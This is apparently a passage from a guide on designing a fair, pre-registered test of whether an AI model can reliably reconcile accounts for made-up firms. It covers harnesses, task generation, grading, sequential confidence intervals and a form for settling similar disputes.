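The two sides test version V in two harnesses and report the results separately. One is a plain published loop with tools for reading files, editing spreadsheets and running code. The booster builds the other, with 40 hours and $2,000 to tune it on practice tasks. The custom harness may make little difference. In the APEX-Accounting tests, a harness built for accounting raised scores by only 1.2 points on average, though Grok 4.5 gained 7.5.

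### Making and grading the tasks

The test needs many new tasks. For *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a generator that combines business scenarios, documents and accounting rules written by people into made-up firms, and computes the correct books for each. In about a third of the main test set, the documents contradict each other, and the right response is to point out the contradiction instead of forcing the books to balance.

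Their generator is public, so model M may have trained on its output. The two sides pay a neutral accountant to write new scenarios for a similar generator, which produces 600 tasks, some with contradictions. They publish a hash of all 600 before the first run, which uses 150 drawn at random, so nobody can make the other 450 easier or harder after seeing the first score.

Each task is about a different firm, so the two sides don't need to cluster the standard errors by firm. Clustering can make a large difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that it tripled the standard error on one reading test.

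Nobody filters the tasks for difficulty either. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models consistently scored high on them, and kept only the hardest firms. That is a sensible way to rank strong models, but the resulting benchmark is poor evidence of how often a model gets ordinary bookkeeping right.

A program grades the answers by comparing balances and discrepancies with the answer key. Even a good language model would be a risky judge here. The judge for APEX-Accounting recognized 97.4% of the criteria that answers had met. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly fail a perfect answer on at least one of 14 criteria about 31% of the time (1 − 0.974¹⁴).

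The answer key can also be wrong. When independent experts solved 20 of the APEX-Accounting tasks from scratch, their answer to one differed from the key. If 5% of the answers in the invented test's key were wrong, a system that solved 84% of the tasks correctly would score about 80%. So before the test, a second accountant solves 30 of the tasks without seeing the key, and the first accountant corrects any faults in the generator. The two sides then publish a new hash.

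If the provider's servers fail during a run, the tester repeats the run. If the model runs out of money or returns nothing, the run counts as a failure. Someone who hasn't seen the grades uses the logs to decide which happened.

### Two looks at the data

Version V gets four runs at each of the 150 tasks in each harness, for a total of 1,200 runs costing at most $12,000. The score for a task is the fraction of its four runs that succeed. Four runs per task is reasonable because, in an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, four runs halve the variance of a one-run test, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

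For planning, the two sides assume that these per-task success rates have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the average is then 0.30/√150, or 2.4 percentage points. With all 600 tasks it would be 1.2 points.

They want to stop at 150 if the result is clear and go on to 600 if it isn't. Because checking the result twice raises the risk of a false verdict, they use 97.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. Each interval has a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that either one misses it is at most 5%.

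A 97.5% interval extends 2.24 standard errors either side of the score, which is ±5.5 points at 150 tasks and ±2.7 at 600. An alternative, Pocock's rule, is slightly more lenient, allowing a 2.94% error rate at each of two looks, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. But that figure is for batches of equal size, and the batches here are 150 and 450 tasks. Splitting the 5% error rate equally between the two looks works for batches of any size.

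The decision rule, which applies to each harness separately, is:

1. If the whole interval is above 80%, the booster wins. If it is all below 80%, the skeptic wins.
2. If the interval includes 80%, version V attempts the other 450 tasks, and the two sides calculate the interval again from all 600.
3. If the second interval still includes 80%, the test has settled nothing. Both sides publish that, and there is no third look.

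These are three possible outcomes in one harness, with the extension for the last:

| Tasks | Score | 97.5% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 82.5% to 93.5% | The booster wins |
| 150 | 70% | 64.5% to 75.5% | The skeptic wins |
| 150 | 83% | 77.5% to 88.5% | Undecided, so extend |
| 600 | 83%, if the score holds | 80.3% to 85.7% | The booster wins |

The score may drop on the 450 new tasks, and the booster needs to average about 82.7% on them to win. A system with a true rate of 83% has about a 60% chance of winning by the end, while one at 88% has about an 85% chance of winning at the first look. The test works well for systems that clear the bar comfortably, but a booster who expects to clear it narrowly should ask for more tasks before signing.

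The extension also assumes that nothing has changed since the original tasks were run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a model that drifts during an evaluation can invalidate a stopping rule. When the extension begins, the tester repeats 30 of the original tasks as a check and leaves the repeats out of the score. A clear shift in the results would void the extension, though 30 tasks would reveal only a large shift.

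### Recomputing the spread

The standard deviation of 0.30 was a guess, so the verdict has to use the standard deviation of the actual task scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates standard errors correctly, including for grouped tasks.

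If the average score is *s̄*, the standard deviation can't be much more than √(*s̄*(1 − *s̄*)), which it reaches when the system always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. Even then, the first two verdicts in the table would hold. At 88% the interval would start at 82.1%, and at 70% it would end at 78.4%. The last verdict might change, because with the largest possible standard deviation, a score of 83% on 600 tasks gives an interval from 79.6% to 86.4%, which includes 80%. The booster wins that case only if the standard deviation is below about 0.33.

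### What the loser can still say

Suppose first that version V scores 70% in both harnesses and the booster loses, then that it scores 88% in both and the skeptic loses. Most of the usual replies run into something they signed:

| Loser | Reply | Agreed term that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | "That's an old model" | The claim names version V, and a newer one can have its turn on the re-run date |
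| Booster | "The prompt was bad" | The booster wrote the prompt for the second harness |
| Booster | "It was unlucky" | Four runs on each of 150 tasks; a system with a true rate of 80% would score 70% or less under once in 10,000 tests |
| Booster | "Ten dollars wasn't enough" | The booster proposed the cap |
| Booster | "It understood the accounts and only added them up wrong" | Success requires correct balances, and both harnesses could run code |
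| Skeptic | "It had seen the answers" | The accountant wrote the scenarios after version V's training ended |
| Skeptic | "Someone helped it" | The tester publishes the full log of every run |
| Skeptic | "They picked the good runs" | The claim counts all 600 runs in each harness |
| Skeptic | "It doesn't really understand accounting" | The claim is about finding discrepancies and getting balances right |
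| Skeptic | "No firm could live with 12% of its accounts wrong" | Both sides defined "reliably" as 80% |
| Skeptic | "Real firms' papers are much messier" | None |

The reply about adding up has some merit. Tumpati and colleagues found that DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet only 7% of the time, but when a program added up the model's own entries, the balance sheet was correct 47% of the time. A booster who expects bookkeeping software to do the adding should say so in the claim.

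The skeptic may also be right that 88% is too low for a business that doesn't check the results. That would be a good reason to require 99% in the next test, but it doesn't change what "reliably" meant in this one.

The reply about messy papers remains open, because the task population contains only made-up firms with readable documents. Tumpati and colleagues argue that a model that fails on clean documents is unlikely to be reliable on real ones, which may have odd layouts, scanning errors or missing pages. A loss here would therefore be fairly good evidence against using version V on real accounts. A win would be much weaker evidence in favor of using it, so a second test on real firms' papers would be needed. That test should probably also let the model ask the client questions, as a human bookkeeper would.

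The booster, too, can still reply that 400 hours of tuning would have succeeded where 40 failed, but that claim would need a separate test.

### If the harnesses disagree

Suppose version V scores 70% in the plain harness and 88% in the booster's. Both verdicts stand, with no averaging. Version V can reliably reconcile these accounts with the booster's harness but not with the plain one. The skeptic has to give up "current models cannot do this" for this task population, and the booster has to name the harness whenever quoting the 88%. Using two harnesses also gives the booster two chances to win by luck. If a system's true rate is exactly 80% in both, the chance of at least one false win is up to 5%, compared with 2.5% for a single harness.

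Different verdicts don't always mean that the harnesses differ. If the scores are 83% and 88%, the first is undecided and the second is a win, but the gap may be luck. Both harnesses attempted the same tasks, so Miller's formula for paired scores applies:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of task scores. With *r* = 0.5 and the standard errors above, the gap of five points has a 97.5% interval from −0.5 to 10.5. The two sides extend the test in the undecided harness only, and leave open whether one harness is better.

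### The re-run date and a form to copy

The verdict applies to version V in January 2027. On August 2, 2027, the two sides will repeat the test with 150 new tasks on the newest model from the same developer, and on version V if the developer still offers it. The January result will stay in the record regardless of the August result.

Anyone who wants to settle a similar dispute can copy this form and fill in the blanks before the first run:

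| Entry | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between … and …, version … of model … will … . Averaged over the task population, at least …% of runs will succeed. |
| Harnesses | A is … and B is … . Each gets its own verdict. … may tune B for … hours with $… , on practice tasks only. |
| Limits | $… and … minutes per run. A run that reaches a limit without an answer fails. Tools allowed: … |
| Tasks | The population is … . … will write … tasks after … and publish a hash of them on … . The first … come from a random draw. |
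| Success | A run succeeds if … . … grades it without knowing … . … checks the key by solving … tasks independently. |
| Faults | The tester repeats a run only if … . … decides this from the logs, without seeing the grades. |
| Runs | … per task. A task's score is the fraction that succeed. |
| Interval | Average task score ± 2.24 × (standard deviation of the task scores) / √(number of tasks). If tasks share source material, use clustered standard errors. |
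| Decision | Interval all above the threshold: the claim passes. All below: it fails. Otherwise add … tasks, once, and recalculate from all of them. If the interval still includes the threshold, the result is "unsettled". |
| Records | … will publish every run, its log and its cost at … by … , whatever the result. |
| Concessions | If the claim passes, the skeptic will publish: "…" If it fails, the booster will publish: "…" |
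| Re-run | On … , with … new tasks, on … |
| Signed | Booster: … Skeptic: … Date: … |
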